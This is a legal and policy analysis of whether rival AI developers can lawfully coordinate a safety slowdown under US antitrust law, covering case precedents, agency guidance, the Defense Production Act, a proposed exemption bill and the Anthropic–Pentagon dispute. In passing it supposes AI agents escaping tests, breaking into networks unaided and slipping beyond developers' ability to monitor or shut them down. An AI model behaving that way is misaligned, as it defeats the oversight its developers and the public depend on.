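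The Supreme Court was willing to assume that the old rates were too low and that defendants got better representation afterwards. It still held the lawyers' boycott illegal per se, without requiring proof that they had market power, because they were competitors who had agreed to withhold their services to get a higher price. An AI company could reply that it isn't trying to raise its prices. That difference is real but only partial, because a joint slowdown would save its members a great deal of money on computing and could protect whichever company was ahead when it began.

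The lawyers also claimed that their boycott was political expression. Under the Court's ruling, competitors may lobby the government together, even for a law that restrains trade, but they may not restrain trade themselves to get that law. So Amodei, Altman and Hassabis would not break the Sherman Act by jointly asking Congress to set the pace of AI development for everyone. An agreement to stop training until Congress acts would be much closer to what the lawyers did.

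### The best case for the rule of reason

A company defending a pact should probably argue that the pact makes the market work better, and stop saying that competition is dangerous.

Developers could defend a common minimum for safety testing without asking a court to find that competition is bad. Their argument would be roughly that customers want AI agents they can trust with their email, money and networks, but can't easily tell which ones are safe. If one company's agents do serious damage, customers will stop trusting every company's agents. Each developer therefore pays the full cost of its own testing but gets only part of the benefit, while careless rivals benefit from testing they didn't pay for. A common minimum would deal with this problem and could leave customers with better products and a bigger market.

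Precedent supports hearing such an argument. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court called restraints on price and output the "paradigmatic examples" of what the Sherman Act prohibits. But it applied the rule of reason to a limit on televised college football, because a sports league cannot exist unless its teams agree on some things. The Court has also said that the per se rule is for practices that judges know from experience are almost always harmful, and judges have no experience with AI companies slowing down for fear of losing control of their models.

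Neither point guarantees much. In *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982), the Court refused to relax the per se rule just because judges knew little about the industry. In the football case, the Court applied the rule of reason and the colleges still lost. AI companies would face the objection that each of them can test its own models, share what it learns and ask for a law without agreeing to slow down. According to Legal 500, the law firm Vinson & Elkins considers the rule of reason a fragile basis for a pact to slow innovation, because an agreement among rivals to produce less is close to the core of what antitrust law forbids. The argument from customers' trust is a good defense of common tests but a much weaker defense of slower progress itself.

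### Four responses to the same danger

Suppose three rival developers find that their newest models can break into corporate networks without human help.

Suppose one of three AI companies announces that it will hold its model back for two months. The other two read the announcement, look at their own test results and wait as well. This is lawful even if the whole industry pauses as a result, because each company made its own decision. Mondaq and the plaintiffs in the California case agree that a company may pace its own models. But a court could infer an agreement from as little as one executive phoning another to ask how long he means to wait, or announcing that his company will wait only while the others do. A careful company would record its own safety reasons when it decides to delay.

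Suppose the three send each other incident reports that explain how their models got out, which safeguards failed and what fixed the problem. This is very probably lawful. Courts judge such exchanges by the rule of reason, and federal enforcers said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The risk comes from including commercial details, such as release dates. If a developer mentions that its next model is due in March, its rivals learn how long they can wait before releasing theirs. They don't need that date to fix their own safeguards, so the report should leave it out.

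A common safety test before release might break antitrust law, depending on what the companies agree to do with the results. If the three publish the same test and each decides for itself how to act on the result, their legal risk is fairly low. If they agree not to release any model that fails, they have agreed on a condition of sale. They could defend it as a quality standard, which industries often set, but standards can also keep competitors out. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), an executive of the leading maker of a boiler safety device helped run the committee that interpreted the industry's safety code. The committee's chairman sent a letter implying that a newcomer's device was unsafe, and the leading maker's salesmen used it to put off customers. The Supreme Court held the society liable. The blogger aicentral, in *The “Safety” Cartel*, sees the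 same danger in AI, where a company that helps set a threshold gains influence over whether and when a rival's model clears it.

An outside body with an open process and a test that small developers can afford would reduce that risk. It would not help if the threshold were so high that no model could pass for a year, because that would amount to a slowdown. Holland & Knight's sketch of a pacing agreement, in which a dangerous capability triggers checks before any further training, falls somewhere between these two cases. It also covers development, when customers are not yet buying anything that could hurt them.

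If the three companies agree to cap the computing power they use for training, they are most likely breaking the law. They would be limiting the main input to their product, much as a cartel sets quotas, and they aren't building or testing anything together that would need such a cap. A sympathetic judge might still apply the rule of reason, but the companies would then have to explain how the cap helps competition, and "it gives us time" is the same argument the engineers made. Unfortunately, a cap would also slow development far more than the incident reports would.

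### Who can sue, and for what

The Justice Department can ask a court to end an agreement, or it can prosecute. Violating Section 1 is a felony. A company can be fined up to $100 million, or more if the judge bases the fine on twice the gain or loss from the violation. An individual can be fined up to $1 million and imprisoned for up to ten years. The department normally reserves criminal charges for conduct like secret price fixing, so executives who announced a pacing agreement openly would more likely face a civil suit. Still, few people would sign an agreement that could send them to prison, even if their lawyers thought that unlikely.

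The FTC can order companies to stop conduct that violates the FTC Act, which prohibits everything the Sherman Act does and somewhat more. It cannot bring criminal charges.

State attorneys general can sue under federal antitrust law for triple damages on behalf of their residents, and most states have antitrust laws of their own. They have already challenged an alleged cut in output that was meant to serve a public purpose. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that the fund managers had used their shares in coal companies to reduce coal production for climate reasons. The FTC and the Justice Department filed a brief supporting the states, and in 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead.

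Private plaintiffs can also claim three times their losses, plus legal fees. If a jury found that subscribers had overpaid by $1 billion, the companies would owe $3 billion, and the plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one company. The loss would be hard to prove, because plaintiffs would have to estimate how good the models would have been without the slowdown. But they don't need to put a figure on their losses to ask a court to end the agreement.

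A rival developer outside the pact would usually gain from its competitors' restraint, so it would struggle to show that a compute cap had hurt it. It would have a much better claim if a shared test kept its model off the market.

If the Trump administration promised not to challenge a pacing agreement, the promise would bind only federal agencies, since states and private plaintiffs have their own right to sue. In 2026, states continued a case against the concert company Live Nation after the Justice Department settled, and they won, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). A federal statement supporting the agreement might persuade a judge, as Mondaq notes, but the judge could ignore it. A later administration could also abandon the promise, since prosecutors have five years to bring charges. Private plaintiffs have four years to sue for damages.

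The oil companies in *Socony-Vacuum* similarly argued that federal officials had known of their buying programme and gone along with it. The Court replied that officials who "winked at" a scheme could not give it immunity, because Congress had specified how companies could get it. The White House Accord therefore gives the AI companies little protection. When Trump had them agree to write standards together, four of the six were already defendants in the California case, a paradox that Legal 500 also points out.

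### What the enforcers have said

The officials who would decide on a federal case mostly say that companies can already cooperate on safety, without addressing whether rivals may slow down together.

Stanley Woodward of the Justice Department said on 17 September that the administration was considering updating its guidance on sharing information about cyber threats, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. He also said that no lab had yet asked for the meeting he was offering. But Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption covering a coordinated slowdown. The companies may have approached other officials, or done so after Woodward spoke.

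Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, thinks the companies are "moat-digging" by seeking regulations that newcomers can't afford, together with permission to cooperate with each other. He says "everyone should be deeply suspicious". Some smaller developers agree. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, objected to rules written by a few companies "behind an antitrust waiver", the Indian Express reported. This worry is sensible for a shared safety test, but it applies less well to a cap on the leaders' own training, which would give Cohere a chance to catch up.

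Two prominent enforcers from the Biden administration are just as sceptical. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor at the FTC, argued that existing laws deal with "dangerous, unvetted or defective products". Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Antitrust Division, said that companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products, and that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety. Outside government, Hanley and Rao (2026) go further and call the request for an exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

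The officials are probably right that companies need no exemption for incident reports and joint testing. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller of Vinson & Elkins also sees more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. Amodei's request for a waiver covering "certain kinds of safety conversations" was partly about such work. But he also wants limits on the rate of progress, which permission to share threat information does not cover. Kanter says that companies need no exemption to work on safety, but he does not say that they may agree to train more slowly.

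The law on cooperation is also less clear than these officials suggest. In December 2024 the Biden administration withdrew the federal guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and Ferguson complained that this "left millions of businesses in the dark". His agency and the Justice Department began work on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one by July, according to aicentral, so a company lawyer could fairly make the same complaint to him.

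The companies also cannot count on today's attitudes lasting. Woodward took over the Antitrust Division in mid-2026 without a formal announcement or consulting the Senate, according to Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers*. He has since defended the role of political appointees in enforcement and said it would be "blatantly unconstitutional" for the department's leaders merely to defer to unelected officials. Giving appointees that role makes it easier for a president to protect a slowdown he likes or attack one he doesn't.

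### What the FTC is investigating

On 30 September, two weeks after Ferguson's remarks, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. This appears to be a consumer protection investigation rather than the start of an antitrust case over the slowdown. A senior official said that the agency was looking into unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, distinguishes it from a 2024 competition inquiry, which examined partnerships between AI developers and big cloud companies. The FTC also opened the new investigation during the summer, before Amodei published his essay.

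On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* relays an Axios report that the demands cover safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC is also seeking marketing materials and intends to question top executives, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. None of these reports mentions talks between the companies or an agreement on speed. The FTC could still open a separate competition case, and Ferguson has been open about his suspicions.

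The investigation may affect Amodei's embedded evaluators before it affects any slowdown agreement. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the investigation also covers METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Holland & Knight name METR as the sort of group that could provide embedded evaluators. If the FTC can demand an evaluator's records and use them against the company that gave the evaluator access, other companies may become more careful about what they show their evaluators.

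## How the government could permit an agreement to slow down

No federal official can waive the Sherman Act, although the press often calls what Amodei wants a "waiver". The Justice Department and the FTC can promise not to sue, and the president can use a power Congress has already given him to protect certain agreements between companies. Anything beyond that needs a new law. These options differ in whom they bind and how long they take, and the quickest give companies the least protection.

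### What the companies asked for

Accounts of Amodei's request differ. Perfil, relaying Bloomberg, described a limited exemption that would let AI companies do more joint work on safety. Miller read the same essay as asking for a waiver to let rival labs discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Neither would be enough for a slowdown, because the companies would also need permission to keep to a joint limit. The request to Congress and regulators that Law360 reported on 7 October went further and covered the slowdown itself.

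Chris Lehane's view that OpenAI's safety talks with its rivals need no waiver contradicts Amodei less than it seems to. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reports that the talks appear to concern cooperation on safety rather than a wider agreement to slow or halt development. Such cooperation is easier to justify without a waiver than an agreement to slow down would be.

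Even the easy case may be harder than he suggests. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing information about risks. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, has testified that antitrust law made members cautious even about discussing how to spot distillation, in which a rival trains its model on the outputs of theirs, and that they had not discussed how to stop it at all. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026), which relays his testimony, argues for a new exemption, and its writers had earlier drafted one. Meserole speaks for companies that would like more legal protection. But those companies lose money and part of their lead when Chinese labs copy their models, so they had a strong reason to work together on this if their lawyers would let them.

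### Why a president's word is not enough

The quickest form of permission would be informal encouragement from the president. Trump could ask the executives to stop training for three months and publicly praise them when they did. The oil companies in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* had roughly this kind of encouragement, and it didn't protect them from antitrust liability.

In the early 1930s, new oil fields in Texas flooded the market, and small refiners with nowhere to store their gasoline sold it for whatever they could get. Under the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933, the president could exempt agreements within an industry from antitrust law by approving them. Harold Ickes, the interior secretary, ran the scheme for oil and asked a Socony-Vacuum executive to help end local price wars. In 1935 the big companies began a programme in which each bought surplus gasoline from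 one or more small refiners, called its "dancing partners". The companies never obtained formal approval for the programme, and they continued it after the Supreme Court struck down the 1933 act that May.

The Roosevelt administration then prosecuted them, and in 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of twelve companies and five individuals. The Court held that official encouragement could not replace the formal approval that Congress required. Otherwise, Justice Douglas wrote, "virtual volunteers" would decide national policy on competition.

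Ickes was a cabinet secretary, but Douglas's reasoning applies to presidents too. If Congress has set a procedure for protecting an agreement, a president who skips it can't give the companies immunity, even by endorsing the plan publicly. An explicit assurance might still help executives in a criminal case, because the Supreme Court has since been reluctant to let the government punish people for doing what its officials told them was legal. The assurance would not stop subscribers or a state from suing.

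### Guidance from the agencies

In April 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC issued a joint statement on sharing information about cyber threats. Companies had been withholding this information because their lawyers had warned them about talking to competitors. The agencies said they did not regard antitrust as "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". They had in mind technical material such as malware signatures, which doesn't reveal a company's prices or plans to its rivals.

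The agencies can issue a statement like this on their own authority, and it covers a whole industry at once. An AI version could let engineers at OpenAI tell their counterparts at Google how a group of agents escaped from a test, without a lawyer approving each call. But it would bind only the agencies. As Mondaq points out, the 2014 statement also doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. A bolder statement couldn't fix that, because the agencies can explain how they read the law but cannot create an exemption.

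The antitrust agencies could go a little further than they did in 2014. An article in Lawfare proposes that they announce they will judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason instead of condemning it as illegal per se. This would do much more to reassure companies that want to run experiments together than companies that want to stop running them. Another article in Lawfare notes that Anthropic wants any credible pause to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides. These terms are sensible, but they also make the pause look more like a detailed agreement among competitors about when to sell their products.

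The Justice Department does not appear to have issued the update that Stanley Woodward said in September it was considering. In October, Mondaq still described the update only as under "reported consideration". In mid-November, antitrust experts surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still asking for guidance. The administration has had since at least April to address the issue, when it promised to help companies coordinate against distillation. Research groups including RAND and the Mercatus Center had also urged the agencies to cover AI security when they replaced their old guidelines on collaboration.

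### Business review letters

A company that wants an answer about its own plan can ask the Antitrust Division for a business review letter. The company describes exactly what it proposes to do, supplies any documents the division requests, and waits to hear whether the division currently intends to sue. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions. Both suit a particular agreement better than general guidance does, because officials have to review its actual terms.

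The division reserves the right to change its mind, but according to its published rules, it has never brought criminal charges after a favourable letter if the company disclosed everything when it applied. That should considerably reassure an executive worried about prison. A letter doesn't stop states or private plaintiffs from suing, however, and a new head of the division could take a different view of a civil case. Trump nominated Adam Candeub to the post in July, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), although Woodward was running the division that autumn.

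These reviews often take months, but the department can move faster. In March 2020 it promised to answer pandemic-related requests within seven days. On 4 April it cleared McKesson, Cardinal Health and three other medical distributors to work with the government to get protective equipment to hospitals. In July it cleared Eli Lilly and five other drug companies to share information about their capacity to make antibody treatments, provided they did not discuss prices.

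In both cases the companies wanted to supply more of something that the public badly needed. AI companies would be asking the division to approve an agreement to supply less, or at least later. The division might well refuse, and because it publishes its letters, a refusal would help anyone who later sued. This may be one reason no lab had requested even a meeting by mid-September. Some of the Chamber of Commerce's experts still thought a letter was the right tool, although one wished for "more confidence that today's antitrust agencies would perform better".

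### The National Cooperative Research and Production Act

Congress passed the first version of this act in 1984 because it feared that antitrust law was discouraging American companies from doing research together. Companies that form a joint research venture can notify the attorney general and the FTC within 90 days of signing a written agreement, and they don't need approval. A court must judge the venture by the rule of reason, and anyone who wins a suit over conduct covered by the notice recovers only their actual losses instead of three times as much. These protections also apply to state claims and private suits, so in that respect they are stronger than a Justice Department letter.

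Unfortunately, they don't quite cover a slowdown. Congress excluded agreements that restrict what the members may research outside the venture, unless the restriction is needed to protect the venture's secrets. Suppose that Anthropic and Google set up a joint laboratory to study why models deceive people. The act would cover the laboratory, but the laboratory alone would not slow the companies down. If they also agreed that neither would train a new model until the laboratory had finished, that promise would slow them down, but the act would not cover it.

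Congress extended the act in 2004 to organisations that develop technical standards, but not to the companies that take part in them. A standards body like the one Hassabis proposed might therefore qualify for protection while Google and OpenAI did not. The act also requires a written agreement, which makes it a poor fit for urgent calls between researchers, according to Just Security. Holland & Knight calls its protection "only partial".

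### What Section 708 requires

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act is the strongest tool that the president already has. It lets the government sponsor a "voluntary agreement" among competitors and gives the companies a defence if anyone sues them over it. The procedure is slow by design:

1. The president finds that conditions may pose "a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs".
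2. He, or a Senate-confirmed official acting for him, consults the companies. The official must first consult the attorney general and the FTC's chair, at least ten days ahead, and get the attorney general's permission to start.
3. The companies and officials draft the agreement at meetings that the sponsoring agency chairs, with the attorney general and the FTC's chair or their representatives present. The agency announces each meeting at least seven days ahead. Outsiders may attend unless it closes the meeting to protect, say, military or trade secrets. Either way, it keeps a verbatim transcript and sends copies to both antitrust agencies.
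4. The sponsoring official certifies in writing that the agreement is necessary and sends a copy to Congress.
5. The attorney general, after consulting the FTC's chair, finds in writing that no plan less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the same purpose, and publishes the finding.

The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, has a right to be heard but no veto, so his dislike of exemptions would matter less here than the attorney general's opinion.

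Once the agreement is in force, the companies must keep minutes and other records and let the sponsoring agency, the Justice Department and the FTC inspect them. Officials may attend the companies' meetings. The agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it, and the sponsor or the attorney general can change or end it at any time.

The defence applies to civil and criminal cases under both state and federal antitrust law. It covers drafting the agreement as well as carrying it out, so it would solve Amodei's problem of needing permission even to talk. But it is a defence rather than complete immunity, so a company that gets sued has to prove that it followed the rules and stayed within the agreement. The company loses the defence if the plaintiff shows that it acted in order to violate antitrust law. The government must also have "authorized and actively supervised" the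 arrangement, so the executives could not run the slowdown by themselves after getting Trump's signature.

It is less certain that a slowdown qualifies at all. Congress wrote the section so that industry could help provide for national defence, which has usually meant supplying goods or services. The Maritime Administration, for example, uses it to arrange for commercial ships to carry military cargo. But the act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, and AI agents taking over the internet, as Amodei forecasts, would threaten that infrastructure. Courts generally defer to presidents on such questions, so a carefully written agreement would probably survive a legal challenge. An opponent could still argue that holding back American AI weakens the country's defence, and could quote Trump's own speeches in support.

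### The pandemic agreement of 2020

Trump's first administration used this power during the pandemic. On 27 March 2020 he gave it to the secretaries of health and homeland security. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of the homeland security department, then drafted an agreement on making and distributing critical medical supplies. It held a public meeting on 21 May and put the agreement into effect on 17 August.

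The agreement was only a framework. Companies that signed it joined committees chaired by FEMA, and these committees then had to write a separate plan for each kind of product. The companies gave FEMA commercially sensitive information, and FEMA limited what each company could learn about its rivals. The first plan, for protective equipment, was not ready until December.

The government took nearly five months to produce a framework and more than eight to produce the first specific plan, while thousands of Americans were dying every week. If officials began work on an AI agreement in early December 2026 and kept to the same schedule, it would take effect in late April 2027 and produce its first limits in August. Amodei's dangerous swarm could arrive between March and September. The government might work faster with a handful of AI companies than it did with a whole medical supply chain. But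 the AI companies do not yet agree on what they should limit, whereas in 2020 everyone roughly understood what masks were for.

A Section 708 agreement would also shift control of a joint slowdown from the companies that proposed it to the government. Officials would chair the meetings at which companies proposed limits, and could inspect records of each company's progress on its next model. They could refuse to approve a cap on computing power but accept a delay before release, or withdraw the antitrust defence if they decided that China was catching up. No company would have to sign, and each could still delay its own models if the agreement ended.

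The president would also have to make a finding that AI may directly threaten national defence. Trump dismissed the executives' fears in September and had announced no such finding by early December. Given what he has said, the finding is probably a bigger obstacle than any of the meetings or transcripts.

### A new statute

Congress could protect a slowdown without asking the president to declare a threat. On 23 July 2026, seven weeks before Amodei's essay, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate, and two representatives introduced it in the House. The bill would exempt agreements to delay or limit the training, testing, release or use of AI. It would also let companies share information about threats, which is the only part that much of the press described.

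The companies would have to act for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing one of six kinds of risk. These include AI that helps someone build a biological weapon, AI that its developer can no longer monitor or switch off, and theft or distillation by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Self-improving AI counts if it creates a substantial risk of one of the other dangers. Before starting a joint delay, the companies would send the head of the Antitrust Division a written notice describing the risk and the proposed restriction.

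Just Security gives a realistic example of how companies might use the bill. Several developers might want to give the government 90 days with a new model instead of 30, but each might fear falling behind if it waited alone. Under the bill, they could send the notice and wait together.

The companies would not need permission, and no official would sit in on their meetings. The bill also sets no maximum length for a delay and keeps the notice secret from the public. These terms are much better for companies than Section 708's and worse for people who suspect that the big developers want to protect their position, although Schiff and Banks did include some safeguards.

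A company that gets sued would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that other motives played no more than an "insubstantial part". A developer might fail this demanding test if it joined a pause because it feared its own model but also because it wanted to spend less on chips before going public. Plaintiffs would certainly search its emails for evidence of the financial motive.

The attorney general could also ask a court to stop a delay, but would have to show that the delay would probably increase the bill's listed risks overall. One of those risks is that China develops or deploys AI in a way that significantly threatens national security. The bill gives companies a right to slow down together, but an attorney general who believed that every slowdown helps China would have a good argument for stopping even an honest safety pause. A judge would then have to decide whether the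 pause would increase the risks.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, which Representative Bob Latta offered to the annual defence bill, is worded more cautiously than the Senate text. It protects companies that exchange information to coordinate a delay, while the Senate text protects the agreement itself. The difference could decide a case, because a waiver that lets companies discuss a delay does not let them carry it out.

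Google supports the bill, according to the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) from Sen. Adam Schiff's office. The Chamber of Commerce's experts mostly opposed any exemption. One warned that Congress might write rules that technology soon makes obsolete, and that agencies can withdraw bad guidance more easily than Congress can repeal a bad law. This is a fair point about information sharing, where companies mainly need reassurance, but it is less persuasive about a joint slowdown, because guidance can't stop a private suit and AI subscribers have already filed one.

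The history of the 2014 statement supports the case for a statute. Companies still had doubts after the agencies issued it, so Congress put the protection into law 20 months later with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. The act may have legalized little that was illegal before, but it made companies' legal position clear. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reported that Congress had extended the act only until December 11, 2026, so even this modest protection was at risk early that month.

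The new exemption depends partly on the same defence bill that would renew the 2015 act. Asianet Newsable relayed an unnamed source's claim that lawmakers had already added the exemption to the bill, while *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported only an attempt. The House had passed its version of the bill, but Senate Democrats voted in July against opening debate on the Senate's, over Trump's military actions involving Iran and the bill's total cost, and the Senate had still not taken it up by early November. If the exemption doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, Schiff and Banks will have to reintroduce it in the next one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) counts 56 Democratic senators in that next Congress.

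## Powers to compel, halt or take over an AI developer

A company that slows down alone needs no antitrust exemption, but the president could still want it to speed up again. The Defense Production Act, which could protect a joint slowdown, also comes closest of any law to letting him order that. The Pentagon threatened to use it against Anthropic in February 2026, then punished the company in another way. In June the government made Anthropic withdraw two models. On this record, Washington can halt an AI developer much more easily than it can compel one.

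### What the Defense Production Act can compel

Title I of the act gives the president two powers over private companies. The first lets him move a government order to the front of the queue. The Pentagon does this regularly, including for software. If it did this for Claude, Anthropic's family of models, Anthropic would have to serve the military before its other customers. This wouldn't speed up the next model, and might slightly delay it by using chips that could have trained it.

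The second power is much broader. The president can require any company he finds capable of fulfilling a government contract to accept it, and he can "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. The government used this power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War and to redirect vaccines and test kits during the pandemic. Presidents have otherwise barely used it, so nobody knows how broadly the courts would let them apply it. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argues in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026) that the answer depends on exactly what the government demands.

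An order to resume a delayed project would raise the question of whether a company must supply something it doesn't already make. Some agencies, including FEMA, think it must. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, thinks Congress would have said so clearly if it had intended this. The regulation mostly supports his view, because a company may normally reject a priority order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed". But the Commerce Department, which answers to the president giving the order, can override that default. If it did, the company would have to rely on the courts, which have recently been sceptical of presidents who claim vast powers under vague statutes.

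If a company finished a model but kept it off the market, as OpenAI did in September, the Pentagon could demand access for its own use. The Pentagon's lawyers would argue that the product exists and that they only want different terms of sale, while the company's lawyers would argue that it doesn't sell the model to anyone. Rozenshtein considered a similar argument about access to Claude without its contractual restrictions and thought the act's broad wording arguably favoured the government. Even if the Pentagon won, it would get the model only for military work, and the public still wouldn't have access.

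The government would have a much weaker case against a company that has postponed training, as Anthropic did in November, because there is no product to supply. It could argue that a training run is a service, since the act defines "services" to include developing critical technology. But nobody can specify a more capable model the way an army can specify which tank it wants. The regulation also requires suppliers to reject a delivery date they can't meet and offer the earliest one they can, so a developer could truthfully answer that it can't deliver a model it knows how to control by the requested date.

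Executives would still take such an order seriously, since anyone who wilfully disobeys can go to prison for up to a year. Rozenshtein expects a company would comply under protest and immediately ask a judge to suspend the order, which a judge can do within days. The company's researchers could resign, because the act gives the president no power to conscript them. Some probably would, since more than 1,000 AI employees had signed the July letter in favour of pacing.

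A president in a hurry might do better to send the slow company's chips to a faster rival than to order the company to do research. This would also be a more conventional use of Title I, which was written with scarce materials in mind. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government couldn't otherwise meet its defence needs without causing appreciable hardship. He could make those findings much more easily about advanced chips than about a model, which its owner can copy at will.

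The act also lets the government demand information. Joe Biden used that power to order developers to report on their training runs and safety tests. Republicans called the order overreach, and Trump has since revoked it. A president who suspected a company of exaggerating its reasons for a delay could start with the same kind of demand, which would be much easier to defend than an order to train a model.

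At the beginning of December 2026, Title I was still in force but would expire within two weeks unless Congress renewed the act again. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals and a lapse as recently as October and November 2025. The latest extension moved the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026, according to the bill's text on GovInfo, the government's publishing site. Trump signed it on 2 September, according to National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*.

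If Congress misses the new date, companies must still carry out contracts the government has already made under the act, according to the law firm Haynes Boone, but the president loses the power to compel new ones. A few provisions don't expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). One is Section 708, which lets the president sponsor industry agreements. Trump invoked it in June for munitions makers, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. During a lapse, he could therefore still use the act to protect a slowdown, but not to order a company to end one.

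A House committee voted 41–0 in April for a bill that would renew the act until 2031. The bill would limit Title I's priority power to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The limit is weaker than it sounds because presidents declare national emergencies themselves, and Trump already has one in force over energy.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

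Anthropic was the first frontier company to put its models on the military's classified networks, and it held a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. In that contract, the Pentagon agreed not to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026, however, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that within 180 days all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use".

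On Tuesday, 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until that Friday to agree or risk losing Anthropic's contract. Officials also warned that they might label the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Some experts told the Associated Press that using the act this way would be unprecedented. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim objected that Congress had not passed the act to help the administration "extort American companies", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026).

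Rozenshtein pointed out that the two threats are hard to reconcile. An order under the act would imply that the military needs Claude, while the label would imply that it can't use Claude safely. But Hegseth didn't need a consistent legal theory if pressure alone would make Amodei give in. Other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI had accepted them for classified work too.

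Amodei refused anyway. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's tools, as Business Today's *Trump vs Anthropic* (2026) reported, and Hegseth announced he would treat the company as a supply-chain risk. According to Lawfare, the administration had apparently dropped its threat to use the Defense Production Act. It never had to defend its reading of Title I in court, so the limits of that power remain as uncertain as before.

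Hegseth issued the formal decision on 3 March under a 2018 law that lets agencies exclude risky suppliers of information technology. He found that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk" that no milder measure could deal with. The department then ordered its staff to remove all Anthropic products from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. It also designated the company under a separate military procurement statute, and Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts.

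Anthropic won the first ruling on 27 August, when Judge Rita Lin in California set aside the designation made under the procurement statute. That statute covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and she held that a company openly enforcing its contract is not an adversary. She also found that officials had wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising the government, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported.

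The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The 2018 law is broader because it covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority didn't doubt Anthropic's good intentions but thought them irrelevant, because the law concerns "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The court also rejected the company's free speech and due process claims. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

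Her reading seems more sensible. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so under the majority's reading the Pentagon could call nearly any of them a supply-chain risk whenever it dislikes a refusal.

The two rulings can stand together because they interpret different statutes. The second allowed the Pentagon to continue removing Claude and to bar contractors from using it in the department's work, but it did not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government. The company said it was considering whether to seek further review. Four days later, Amodei signed the accord on "super intelligence" with Trump at the White House.

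The contract was worth little relative to Anthropic's value, which Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) put at $380 billion in February. The effect on other companies may matter more. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute argued that blacklisting one developer shows the rest what the government is willing to do to them.

### Refusing a use and delaying a model

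Delaying a new model is quite different from what Anthropic did in February. The Pentagon already had Claude on its networks and wanted to use it in ways Anthropic forbade. If a company delays its next model, the military keeps the old one on the same terms, and no rival government customer gets the new one first. Commanders might be annoyed by the delay, but the company isn't telling them how to fight.

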